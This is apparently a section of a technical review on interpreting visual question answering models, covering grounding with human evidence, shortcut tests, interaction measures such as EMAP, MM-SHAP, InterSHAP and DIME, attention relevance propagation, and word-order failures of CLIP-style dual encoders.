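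Ying and colleagues then compared plausibility with accuracy for 4 million individual predictions. They also estimated how faithful each explanation was by keeping or removing the regions it ranked highest. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed fully with the human evidence, and about 12.5% of the time when it disagreed most. Among the least faithful, agreement with the human evidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. They acknowledge that this correlation need not be causal. It still gives a practical reason to care about faithfulness, because a plausible heatmap suggests a correct answer only if it reflects the model's computation.

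Reich and Schultz (2024) raised a different objection in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, that earlier experiments had trained and tested the methods under unsuitable conditions. UpDn receives only what its object detector finds. If the detector misses the cow in a photograph, no training can make the model base "cow" on the right region. Reich and Schultz found that the input contained all the necessary objects and attributes for only 30% of their GQA training questions. The usual way of transferring human evidence to detected regions added more errors, because it checks only whether the positions overlap. It marked an average of 5.4 regions per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the content also had to match. More than half of the "relevant" regions were therefore wrong, and the human evidence in such experiments is closer to random evidence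 than it seems.

To correct this, Reich and Schultz described each region with word vectors for the object's name and attributes, and added any missing information to the training data. They then tested UpDn on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. With the usual training data, VisFIS raised accuracy under changed priors from 55.9% to 57.6%, and HINT lowered it to 54.8%. With the corrected data, VisFIS raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, and HINT raised it to 64.2%. Even aligning attention weights, which Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues had found ineffective, now raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

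These results support the claim that poor inputs had masked some of the benefit. But correcting the data added 6.6 points even without training on evidence, slightly more than VisFIS added on top of that. The main comparison also has no models trained on random evidence, so it does not rule out Shrestha and colleagues' explanation for the smaller gains. Comparing evidence matched by content with evidence matched by position alone partly fills this gap. All four methods did better with content matching, by 2.4 points for VisFIS and less than one for HINT and SCR. On VQA-HAT, the corrections brought no consistent benefit. Reich and Schultz suggest that its sparse annotations and more open questions make the relevant information difficult to determine.

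### Shortcuts that remain

A model can also pass a test with changed priors without using the relevant part of the image. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz checked whether each answer in such tests relied on the objects the question was about. On GQA with changed priors, about two thirds of the correct answers from both UpDn and LXMERT failed this check. UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but 29.7 of those percentage points came from answers that failed. For LXMERT, the figures were 53.5% and 36.2 points.

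They treat every such answer as a shortcut, which is strict because surrounding objects can be legitimate evidence. A person might identify a half-hidden animal from the saddle on its back, for example. But if models can answer so many questions correctly without the relevant objects, accuracy on these tests is not good evidence that a model uses those objects.

Reich and Schultz therefore built a test that requires models to use the image information. They took GQA questions whose answer is the name of an object, kept the question, and changed the object in the model's input, for instance from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer changed too. UpDn scored 40.1% with the original objects and 16.3% with the changed ones, while LXMERT fell from 42.0% to 13.8%. A rule-based system that looks up the relevant object reached 81.2% with the changed objects, so the task was feasible.

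When they trained UpDn on inputs with the missing information added, its accuracy on the altered questions rose to 64.4%. The training questions and answers were unchanged, so this gain cannot come from a change in the language priors. A plausible reason is that a model learns little from objects that are often missing or mislabelled, and relies on the question instead. The altered test somewhat favours this training, because the inserted objects are always labelled correctly, unlike detected objects in ordinary photographs.

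The neural models in these 2024 experiments date from 2018 to 2021, so their error rates do not apply to today's generative vision-language models. Shortcuts are still possible, since Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy found questions in 2026 that such models could answer from the text alone. To test whether a model takes a shortcut on a given question, researchers can again change the relevant object, keep the question the same, and check whether the answer changes.

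## 2020–2023: measuring whether image and question interact

A fused-embedding model from 2016 combines an image vector and a question vector in one step, so an explanation can start from what each vector contributes to that step. From 2019, researchers increasingly used transformers for VQA, many of which have no such step. A transformer treats its input as a set of tokens and, in each layer, updates each token's vector with a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors. When image and text tokens exchange information in several layers, researchers cannot tell from the architecture alone how much an answer depends on the combination of image and question, so they began to measure it.

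### A transformer without a fusion point

Tan and Bansal (2019), in *LXMERT*, built a model that became a standard test case for these measurements. An object detector first finds 36 objects in the photograph, and the model turns each object's appearance and position into a vector. Nine layers then process the question's words by themselves, and five layers process the objects by themselves. Five cross-modality layers follow. In each of them, every word $i$ first computes a matching score $a_{ij}$ with every object $j$. Leaving out some learned matrices, the word's vector then receives the update

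$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(a_{ik})},$$

where $v_j$ is the object's vector. At the same time, every object receives a weighted sum of the word vectors. The words then exchange information among themselves, as do the objects, and the next layer repeats the procedure. The model also puts an extra token, which stands for no word, in front of the question. For VQA, a classifier turns this token's final vector into answer scores.

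When a model is asked "What color is the banana?", the vector for "banana" may take in information from the region with the fruit in the first cross-modality layer, while the region's vector takes in information from "color" and "banana". In the second layer, "banana" may draw on the same region again, but the region's vector now contains part of the question. After five such layers, every vector contains information from both the image and the text. A high attention weight on the fruit in the last layer may therefore bring in information that came from the question. Researchers no longer have a separate pair of vectors $q$ and $v$ whose product they could study, so they have to either treat the whole network as a function $f(t, v)$ of a text and an image or follow the information through all the layers.

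LXMERT correctly answers 72.5% of the test questions in VQA 2.0 and 60.3% in GQA. Tan and Bansal list 44.3% and 41.1% for models that receive only the question. The gap shows that the image helps, but it is not evidence of a cross-modal interaction, because an additive model, which sums separate contributions from the image and the question, can also use the image.

### Projecting a model onto an additive one

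Researchers often inferred interaction when a flexible model beat a linear one, crediting the flexible model's ability to combine image and text. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, object that the flexible model may just process the text or the image better, without combining them. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), compares a model with an additive approximation of itself.

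Suppose a dataset contains $N$ texts $t_1,\dots,t_N$, each with its own image $v_1,\dots,v_N$. EMAP runs the model on all $N \times N$ pairings, including the mismatched ones. It averages each text's scores over all the images and each image's scores over all the texts. For each original pair, it then adds the two averages and subtracts the overall mean $\mu$:

$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \mu .$$

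One equation in the paper adds the mean $\mu$, but the algorithm and the worked example subtract it. Subtracting is correct because it makes EMAP return an additive model unchanged. If $f(t,v) = a(t) + b(v)$, the first average is $a(t_i)$ plus the mean of $b$, and the second is $b(v_i)$ plus the mean of $a$. Subtracting $\mu$, which is the sum of the two means, leaves $a(t_i) + b(v_i)$. If there are several possible answers, the same holds for each answer's score.

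The table gives an invented example with two questions and two photographs. Each entry is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no".

| | Dog photograph | Cat photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a dog?" | 9 | −3 | 3 |
| "Is there a cat?" | −5 | 3 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The dataset pairs the dog question with the dog photograph and the cat question with the cat photograph. The model correctly answers "yes" to both. The projected values are $3 + 2 - 1 = 4$ and $-1 + 0 - 1 = -2$, so the additive version answers "no" to the second question, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

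In both cases, the model's value exceeds the projected one by 5. This remainder is the pair difference averaged over the dataset, with every question and every photograph used in turn as the baseline. For the dog pair, using the cat question and cat photograph as baselines gives $9 - (-3) - (-5) + 3 = 20$. The other three combinations of baselines give 0, because at least one baseline is the same as the input it replaces, so the average is 5. Because its baselines come from the dataset, EMAP needs no grey patches or blank questions. However, it does run the model on mismatched pairs, such as a question about a banana with a photograph of a tennis match, and the scores for these may be as hard to interpret as those for a blank image.

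Hessel and Lee prove that the projection is the closest additive approximation to the model's scores, in the sense of the smallest squared error over all $N^2$ pairings. The number of runs grows quickly, since 500 examples already need 250,000. For large datasets they use repeated random samples of 500. (For dual encoders, algebra provides a shortcut, which belongs with the discussion of word and patch pairs below.)

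### What removing the interactions costs

Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on artificial data in which the label depends on whether the dot product of two random vectors is positive. No additive model can learn this rule. A neural network reached 99.0% accuracy, but its additive projection reached 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Applying EMAP to LXMERT lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, which has paired photographs, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4% and 18.1%, respectively. These figures are averages over 15 samples of 500 questions. LXMERT therefore relies on interactions between image and question for many of its correct answers. The additive part of its scores, which EMAP keeps, is about as accurate as a model that receives only the question.

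Additive models can score above 40.5%, however. A question-only model is additive, with an image part of zero, and Tan and Bansal report 44.3% for one, although on different test questions. EMAP finds the additive model whose scores are closest to LXMERT's over all image-question pairings, most of which never occur in the data, rather than the additive model that answers the most questions correctly.

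The results were very different for seven classification tasks on social media posts. Nobody had balanced these datasets to make image and text interact. For each task, Hessel and Lee trained an additive linear model and several models that can model interactions between image and text. The table compares the linear model with the best of the other models and with that model's projection. The measures differ between tasks, but higher is always better.

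| Task | Linear model | Best interactive model | Its projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: intent of the post | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: semiotic relation of image and caption | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: contextual relation of image and caption | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: whether the image adds meaning and shows what the text mentions | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: which of two posts is more popular | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
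| Twitter: sentiment, small dataset | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, larger dataset | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

In the last row, the best interactive model beats the linear one by 4.8 points, but its projection is only 0.2 points less accurate than the model itself. The gain must therefore come mainly from better processing of the text, the image, or both separately, so comparing the accuracy of two models can wrongly suggest interaction. Projection causes a noticeable loss of accuracy only on the fourth task, where it is 2.4 points. On the other six, the model and its projection choose the same label in more than 95% of cases.

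A model's scores can contain interaction even when EMAP's additive projection barely lowers its accuracy. Suppose the model's margin for "yes" is 3 when a word and an image feature are both present, and −2 in the other three cases. This is an AND, with a pair difference of 5. If the dataset contains all four cases equally often, the projected margins are 1.75 when both are present, −0.75 when only one is, and −3.25 when neither is. Every answer stays the same, because an additive score with a threshold can also decide an AND. EMAP's accuracy test therefore detects only interactions that change answers, and finding the others requires comparing the original and projected scores.

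The seven results also do not show that the tasks require no interaction. Hessel and Lee suggest that models may need more data to learn interactions, or better encoders to supply the information that should interact. They also examined logical rules over yes/no features. With one text feature and one image feature, an additive model can represent 14 of the 16 possible rules. With three of each, it could represent none of the more than five million rules they sampled at random. An additive model that does well on a dataset may therefore still fail on new examples that test the intended rule more thoroughly.

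EMAP's result depends on the dataset as well as the model. In the dog and cat example, adding photographs to the dataset would change the averages and therefore the additive part of the first answer, although the model's score for that answer would still be 9. Hessel and Lee also use EMAP to find individual examples in which the projection changes the answer. One is a tweet with a picture of a dog whose eyebrows may be hard to notice without the caption. They present these examples with caveats, and EMAP does not identify the words or image regions responsible.

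### How much each input contributes

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) instead measures what proportion of a model's output comes from the text and what proportion from the image. Earlier measures removed or swapped one input and recorded the drop in accuracy. They assign no importance to the image when the answer is wrong both with and without it, even if the model used the image to reach its wrong answer. They also fail when the task is to judge whether a caption matches a photograph. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will probably also reject the caption when the photograph is missing, so the photograph again appears unimportant.

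MM-SHAP therefore uses the model's output instead of its accuracy. It divides the image into patches, usually 16, and estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every word token and patch. To remove a word, it substitutes the model's mask token, and to remove a patch, it sets the pixels to zero. With $p$ tokens in total, it samples $2p+1$ combinations of present and absent tokens instead of running all $2^p$. The text share is then

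$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|},$$

and the rest is the image share.

Parcalabescu and Frank measured these shares for LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF, a model that has separate encoders followed by cross-modal layers. On VALSE, a benchmark that changes one phrase in a caption so that it no longer fits the photograph, the average text share for correct captions was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for the ALBEF models. On VQA, it was 51.5% for LXMERT and 66.7% for the ALBEF model trained on that task. They did not test CLIP on VQA because it has no answer classifier. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether vision-language models generally favour text or images, and these results suggest that the balance depends on the model and the task.

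The shares have little to do with accuracy. In the counting part of VALSE, LXMERT ranked the correct caption above the altered one in 69.2% of cases when the correct numbers were small. When the altered captions had the small numbers, this fell to 42.6%, probably because the model is biased toward numbers it has often seen. The text share barely changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank count this stability as a strength, since they want to measure how much a model uses each input, not how well it performs. But it also means that the share did not reveal a bias that reversed many of the model's choices.

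An additive model and an AND model can have the same Shapley values, so MM-SHAP cannot distinguish them, although EMAP can. An MM-SHAP text share of 50% is therefore not evidence that image and text interact. LXMERT's text share of 51.5% on VQA is compatible with no interaction at all, but its loss of 30 points under EMAP shows that the model needs this interaction.

CLIP's balance may come partly from the dot product. If blanking either input reduced the score to zero, the Shapley values of image and text would be equal for every photograph and caption, as they are for $qv$. The dot product cannot be the whole explanation, because CLIP's vectors for masked inputs are not zero and MM-SHAP adds up absolute values. Parcalabescu and Frank expected CLIP to be balanced because it keeps the two inputs separate until the end. Under either explanation, the result reflects the model's design more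 than its use of any particular photograph.

Because MM-SHAP sums absolute Shapley values, it can also give the text a high share when the words' contributions cancel out. If two words have values of $+5$ and $-5$ and the image has $+1$, the text share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the words' net contribution is zero and the image accounts for the whole change in the output. The 91% correctly reflects the model's strong reaction to individual words, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the text decided the answer.

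*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) extends MM-SHAP to generative models. It rescales its heatmaps separately for image and text, because high contributions from one would otherwise hide differences within the other.

### A share for the interaction itself

A later measure, InterSHAP, separates the contributions of individual inputs from the interaction terms, which belong to combinations of inputs, and gives the size of the interaction terms as a percentage of the total. With two inputs, the interaction term is proportional to the pair difference, so it is zero for an additive model.

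*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applies InterSHAP to a model that predicts the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity. The paper computes the measure on the logarithm of the predicted risk, because taking the exponential would multiply the contributions and create interaction that the network had not learned. Computing the measure on probabilities causes the same problem in visual question answering (VQA).

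Researchers now also use InterSHAP to evaluate training methods. *MSCR* (2026) reports a higher interaction share after training designed to make models combine their inputs. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison over 15 random seeds, but reports that the estimates vary too much to rank the methods on datasets of 686 and 138 examples. A higher share is also not necessarily an improvement, because InterSHAP measures the size of the interactions, while EMAP tests whether they make the answers more accurate.

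### Separate heatmaps for the two parts

None of these percentages tells a user where in the photograph the interaction takes place. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, combine EMAP's averages with LIME, the method of hiding random parts of an input that Wu and Mooney had used. They split the model into an additive part and an interaction part,

$$M(t,v) = \mathrm{UC}(t,v) + \mathrm{MI}(t,v),$$

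where UC (unimodal contributions) is the projected score and MI (multimodal interactions) is what remains. They then run LIME on each part, once for the image with the question fixed and once for the question with the image fixed. The user gets four explanations.

For example, when asked "What is the table made of?" about a photograph of a glass table, a bottle and a wine glass, LXMERT answers "glass". An ordinary LIME heatmap highlights both the table and the bottle, so it doesn't show whether the model confused the two. DIME produces separate heatmaps for the additive image part, which highlights all the glass objects, and the interaction part, which highlights only the table. This suggests that glass anywhere in the picture favours the answer "glass", and that the table adds further support in combination with the question.

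Lyu and colleagues tested whether DIME separates additive contributions from interactions, using artificial data where the right explanation is known. The label depended on the sum of all entries of two vectors, plus their dot product, and a simple model learned this rule with 97.3% accuracy. Across the ten entries of the first vector, DIME's additive explanation correlated at 0.98 with the true additive contributions and barely at all with the interaction. Its interaction explanation correlated at 0.96 with the true products. Ordinary LIME mixed the two, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.63. This is good evidence that DIME works when the model is simple and has learned the rule.

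In their test on LXMERT, they kept the photograph, replaced the question, and measured how much the heatmaps for the same answer changed. The cosine distance was 0.001 for the additive image part and 0.808 for the interaction part. The additive image part is an average over many questions, so by construction it hardly depends on the current one, and the 0.001 only confirms that the software follows the formula. The 0.808 shows that the interaction heatmap responds to the question, but not that it responds correctly.

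In a user study, five people with some knowledge of machine learning looked at 52 VQA examples and judged whether LXMERT's answer came mainly from the text, the image, their interaction, or both kinds of contribution. With DIME, their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and a measure of their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57. The correct classifications were unknown, so the study cannot show that they judged more accurately. Participants always saw the ordinary LIME explanation first, so a second look at the same example might have raised their confidence anyway.

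The interaction heatmap is still a first-order attribution. Suppose one model matches the word "dog" with the left region and "cat" with the right, and another does the reverse. Both models can produce the same scores for the two words and the two regions. Distinguishing them requires a pair attribution, which *MultiSHAP* (2025) estimates with Shapley-style averages.

Like EMAP, DIME depends on the chosen dataset and requires many model runs. After the initial $N^2$ runs, each version of the image with parts hidden needs another $N$ runs, one for each question in the sample. DIME also needs continuous scores. When Lyu and colleagues tried it on a model that returns only a single answer, hiding parts of the input often left the answer unchanged, which made the explanation meaningless.

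### Following relevance through the layers

All the methods so far treat the model as a black box. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) instead follows the attention weights through the network. Each attention layer has several heads, each with its own matrix of attention weights $A$. For each head, the method multiplies every weight in $A$ by the gradient of the answer score with respect to that weight. It then sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads to get a single matrix $\bar A$. This removes weights that do not affect the answer, which a plain attention heatmap would still show.

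The method keeps a running record of how much each token has received from every other token. Let $R^{tt}$ be the table for words receiving from words, $R^{ii}$ the one for regions receiving from regions, and $R^{ti}$ the one for words receiving from regions. (A fourth table, $R^{it}$, covers the reverse direction.) At the start, every token contains only itself, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the other two tables contain only zeros. When words attend to words, the updates are

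$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar A R^{ti}.$$

The second update passes on what the words have already received from the image. If "banana" has a relevance of 0.4 for the fruit region, and the extra token at the front of the question attends to "banana" with a value of 0.5 in $\bar A$, the extra token gains $0.5 \cdot 0.4 = 0.2$ for the fruit region. When words attend directly to regions, the update is

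$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^{\top} \bar A\, \bar R^{ii},$$

where $\bar R$ is a normalised version of each table. It accounts for the mixing that took place within the text and within the image before the two met. (A further rule updates $R^{tt}$, since the regions may already contain information from words.) At the end, the extra token's row in $R^{tt}$ gives the relevance of each word, and its row in $R^{ti}$ gives the relevance of each region.

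The result is a plausible account of where information could have travelled, but its values need not add up to the answer score. The updates also leave out what the network's other layers do to the vectors. Because the method discards negative products, it can't show that a region counts against the answer. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) treats the direction of an input's effect as a separate requirement, and tests whether nine explanation methods get it right.

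$R^{ti}$ has an entry for every pair of a word and a region, which records whether information flows from the region through the word's vector to the answer. The entry is positive whenever this happens, even if the word's own meaning makes no difference to the region's effect on the answer. It is therefore not a pair attribution, because an interaction is a property of the output and not of the route information takes through the network.

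### Removing words and regions from LXMERT

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 VQA validation questions. They removed either words or image regions in order of relevance, kept the other input complete, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area is better when the most relevant tokens are removed first, as in the deletion test, and a larger area is better when the least relevant are removed first. The table gives the results for LXMERT.

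| Method | Regions, most relevant first | Regions, least relevant first | Words, most relevant first | Words, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |
| Their earlier method | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
| Last layer's attention weights | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 59.21 | 60.08 | 34.14 | 37.99 |
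| Attention weights combined over all layers | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |

The new method is best in every column. Its lead over their earlier method, designed for transformers with a single kind of input, is less than two points for regions and less than half a point for words. They describe the advantage for images as large, but it is large only compared with the weaker methods. The poor result for attention weights on words is more striking, and is another reason not to use such weights alone as explanations.

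The curves for regions and words also have different ranges. Parcalabescu and Frank report that LXMERT still answers 31% of VQA questions correctly without the image, but only 8% without the text. Removing regions can therefore lower accuracy by much less than removing words can, so methods have less room to differ in the first two columns.

Chefer and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. Without the running record, the area for the most relevant regions rose from 51.10 to 60.40 (lower is better), so following information through several layers matters. Without the correction for earlier mixing within the text and the image, the area was 50.57, slightly better than with the full method. They suggest that the correction matters little here because LXMERT has only 36 regions, and the top region is usually the same either way. The correction did help in their tests on an object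 detection model.

These tests always keep one input complete, so they cannot show whether a word and a region mattered together. A method can score well on both the word test and the region test without identifying which word depended on which region.

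## 2021–2026: models that answer by comparing embeddings

Image and text interact in several layers of LXMERT, but in a dual encoder they interact only when the model compares the two finished vectors. This makes the dual encoder's decision easier to break into parts, but it also limits what the model can decide.

### How CLIP learns to match

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and treats them as tokens. The text encoder is a transformer that puts a marker at the end of the text and uses the marker's final vector to represent the whole text. Each encoder has a learned matrix that converts its output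 to a common length.

During training, the model receives $N = 32{,}768$ image-text pairs at a time. If $u_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $w_j$ the vector of text $j$, their score is

$$s_{ij} = e^{t}\,\frac{u_i \cdot w_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|w_j\|} .$$

The fraction is the cosine, and $e^t$ is a learned scale that cannot exceed 100. Training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

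This method, called contrastive training, rewards the model when image $i$ matches its own text better than the other 32,767 texts (the first term) and when text $i$ matches its own image better than the other images (the second term).

Small differences in cosine can change the probabilities a lot. With a scale of 100 and two candidate texts, cosines of 0.27 and 0.25 become probabilities of 88% and 12%. As with iBOWIMG's answer scores, only the differences between candidates affect the probabilities, so a single cosine means little by itself.

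Radford and colleagues chose matching because it is efficient. They had first trained a transformer to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Replacing prediction with matching made the simpler model learn four times faster.

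### Answering by the best match

To classify a photograph, Radford and colleagues write each class name into a sentence, such as "A photo of a dog.", and choose the sentence whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. They use sentences instead of bare labels because CLIP's training texts are rarely single words and a bare label can be ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine).

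Radford and colleagues point out that CLIP then works as a linear classifier of the image vector, with weights that the text encoder computes from the sentences. If all vectors have length one, the margin between two answers about the banana is

$$s_{\text{yellow}} - s_{\text{green}} = e^t\, u\cdot(w_{\text{yellow}} - w_{\text{green}}).$$

A heatmap for the score of "the banana is yellow" may mostly show what makes the picture match the word "banana", which raises the score of "the banana is green" just as much. Explaining why the yellow caption scored higher requires attributing the difference between the two scores.

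In *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2021) tried this procedure on VQA 2.0, combining each question with each candidate answer in the form "question: … answer: …" and choosing the best match. They describe the results as near chance. They do not state the units, but if the numbers are fractions, their best CLIP model got 44.6% on yes/no questions, 11.8% on number questions and 3.4% on the rest. A smaller one got only 3.7% on yes/no questions, presumably because it mostly chose answers other than "yes" or "no", since guessing between those two would give about 50%. Models given only the question reach about 44% on the whole dataset.

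One likely reason is that captions rarely look like a question followed by an answer. *DataComp* (2023) suggests this explanation after its own CLIP models also struggled with this format. Their VQA accuracy still correlated strongly (0.877) with their ImageNet accuracy, so better encoders did help.

In *CLIP Models are Few-shot Learners*, Song, Dong and colleagues (2022) turned the questions into statements instead. *UniFine* (2023), which uses the same procedure, describes the steps. The language model T5 rewrites "What color is the banana?" as a statement with a blank, such as "The color of the banana is ___". T5 then keeps the $K$ candidate answers most likely to fill the blank, and CLIP compares the $K$ completed sentences with the image. A small $K$ removes many correct answers before CLIP can choose them, but with a large $K$ the extra answers make CLIP more likely to choose a wrong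 one.

This filter is a deliberate language prior. T5 chooses the shortlist without using the image, so if it drops "blue", the system cannot give the right answer for a banana painted blue. A heatmap of CLIP's score would not show why, because CLIP never scored "blue", so an explanation of the whole system has to include the shortlist.

Shen and colleagues had more success using CLIP as the image encoder of a fused-embedding model. In one such model, MCAN, replacing an ImageNet-trained convolutional network with CLIP's version of the same network raised accuracy on VQA 2.0 from 67.5% to 71.7%. MCAN receives a grid of image vectors, taken before CLIP reduces the image to a single vector, and learns from VQA examples how to use them. Because direct matching differs in both respects, comparing the two results does not show how much accuracy is lost by using a single vector.

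However, the grid can be a poor guide to location. MCAN reached only 56.3% with the patch vectors of a CLIP vision transformer. An object detector trained on the same vectors had an average precision of only 0.03, against 3.14 for the ImageNet-trained network. But the transformer did about as well as CLIP's convolutional network in a navigation task that used only the single output vector. Shen and colleagues suspect that the transformer's patch vectors lack information about where things are. Contrastive training scores only the final vector, so a patch's vector need not describe what is in that patch. This is a reason to be careful with heatmaps that compare patch vectors with a text.

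### One vector for every question

CLIP computes the image vector without using the question, so it has the same few hundred numbers to work with for "What color is the banana?", "How many chairs are there?" and "What is to the left of the sink?". A model like LXMERT can use the question to select information from image regions, but CLIP can only compare its image vector with the vectors of complete sentences. The image vector may represent the fruit, the chairs and the sink but not the relations between them.

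Suppose each encoder adds up one vector per concept. The text "a red cube and a blue sphere" becomes red + cube + blue + sphere, and "a blue cube and a red sphere" becomes the same sum. The two captions get equal scores for every image, however good the image encoder is. To tell them apart, the text encoder needs a vector for "red cube" that differs from the sum of "red" and "cube", and the image encoder needs a matching one. Matching colors to objects in this way is called attribute binding. A transformer can learn it, but contrastive training does little to encourage it. A batch of captions from across the internet rarely contains two with the same words in a different arrangement, so the words alone are usually enough to match an image to its caption.

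*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) tests for these failures with a benchmark called ARO (attribution, relation and order). An earlier benchmark, Winoground, has only 400 cases and mixes relations with world knowledge and other difficulties, so it supports few conclusions about any one of them. ARO has four larger tasks, in which the model has to choose the correctly arranged caption for an image. One tests which attribute belongs to which object, one tests relations between objects, and two test word order. Several models scored at or below chance.

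*Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) describes the word-order tasks, which use captions from two photograph collections, COCO and Flickr30k. Each image comes with its true caption and four scrambled versions. One version shuffles the nouns and adjectives, and another shuffles everything else. A third shuffles the order of three-word groups, and the fourth shuffles the words within each group. The model passes if the true caption gets the highest similarity to the image, so random guessing would pass 20% of the time.

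A low score on these tasks is more informative than a high one. Scrambled captions are usually ungrammatical, so a language model could find the true caption without the image. A model that fails has therefore missed a difference detectable from the text alone.

These failures also affect how to read a heatmap. For the caption "the dog chases the cat", a heatmap that marks both animals looks right. It may be faithful even if the model gives "the cat chases the dog" the same score, because both animals raised the score. But it is not evidence that the model recognised which animal was chasing the other.

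### Missing from the vectors or lost in the comparison

A dual encoder can fail on word order either because its vectors don't contain the arrangement at all or because they contain it in a form that the dot product cannot use. Here is an invented example of the second case, with four-entry vectors.

| | Dog chases cat | Cat chases dog |
|---|---|---|
| Text vector | $(1, 1, 0.1, 0)$ | $(1, 1, -0.1, 0)$ |
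| Image vector | $(1, 1, 0, 0.1)$ | $(1, 1, 0, -0.1)$ |

Both encoders record who is chasing whom, but the text encoder uses the third entry and the image encoder uses the fourth. All four pairings of a text with an image therefore have a dot product of 2, so the scores don't distinguish the matching pairs from the others. Moving the third entry of the text vectors into fourth place would give 2.01 for the matching pairs and 1.99 for the others. If a simple learned conversion of this kind lets a real model match texts to images correctly while its encoders stay fixed, the information was already in the vectors. If it doesn't, the information may be missing or may need a more complicated conversion.

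*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the text encoders alone, which removes the image encoder as a possible cause. Each item in the benchmark, SugarCrepe++, has two differently worded descriptions of the same image and a third with a changed meaning. For example, the first two might be "a black dog chases a white cat" and "a white cat runs from a black dog", and the third "a white dog chases a black cat". The encoder passes if the embeddings of the first two are closer to each other than either is to the third. If the three cosine similarities were in random order, it would pass a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of items passed by the larger versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2, a dual encoder from 2025.

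| Change in the third description | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Different object | 83.0 | 74.4 |
| Different attribute | 56.7 | 66.9 |
| Different relation | 42.5 | 52.1 |
| Attributes swapped | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| Objects swapped | 13.5 | 30.6 |

CLIP does well when a sentence introduces a new object, but its accuracy falls below a third when the same words are rearranged. Its text vectors therefore depend more on which words occur than on what the sentence means, and the failures on image-text tests cannot all come from the image encoder or from a mismatch between the encoders. However, this test also uses the cosine, so it could miss word order recorded in a small part of the vector.

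SigLIP 2 is much better with swapped attributes but still scores below a third with swapped objects. The SigLIP models treat each pairing in a batch as a separate yes-or-no decision, with a loss of $-\log\sigma(s)$ for a true pair and $-\log\sigma(-s)$ for a false one, where $\sigma$ converts a score $s$ to a probability. The comparison cannot show whether this loss caused the improvement, since SigLIP 2 also has a text encoder about eight times as large and was trained on three times as many samples. MetaCLIP 2, another recent successor, is still a dual encoder, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* uses it to measure how pairs of words such as "black" and "dog" affect a heatmap.

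The difference between the two reasons matters for explanations. If the image vector records who is chasing whom but the comparison doesn't use it, someone who inspects the vector will find information that did not affect the score.

### VL-JEPA

VL-JEPA (for "joint embedding predictive architecture"), which Chen and colleagues proposed in December 2025, still answers by comparing vectors. It predicts the answer's vector from the image and the question together, instead of using the same image vector for every question as earlier models did.

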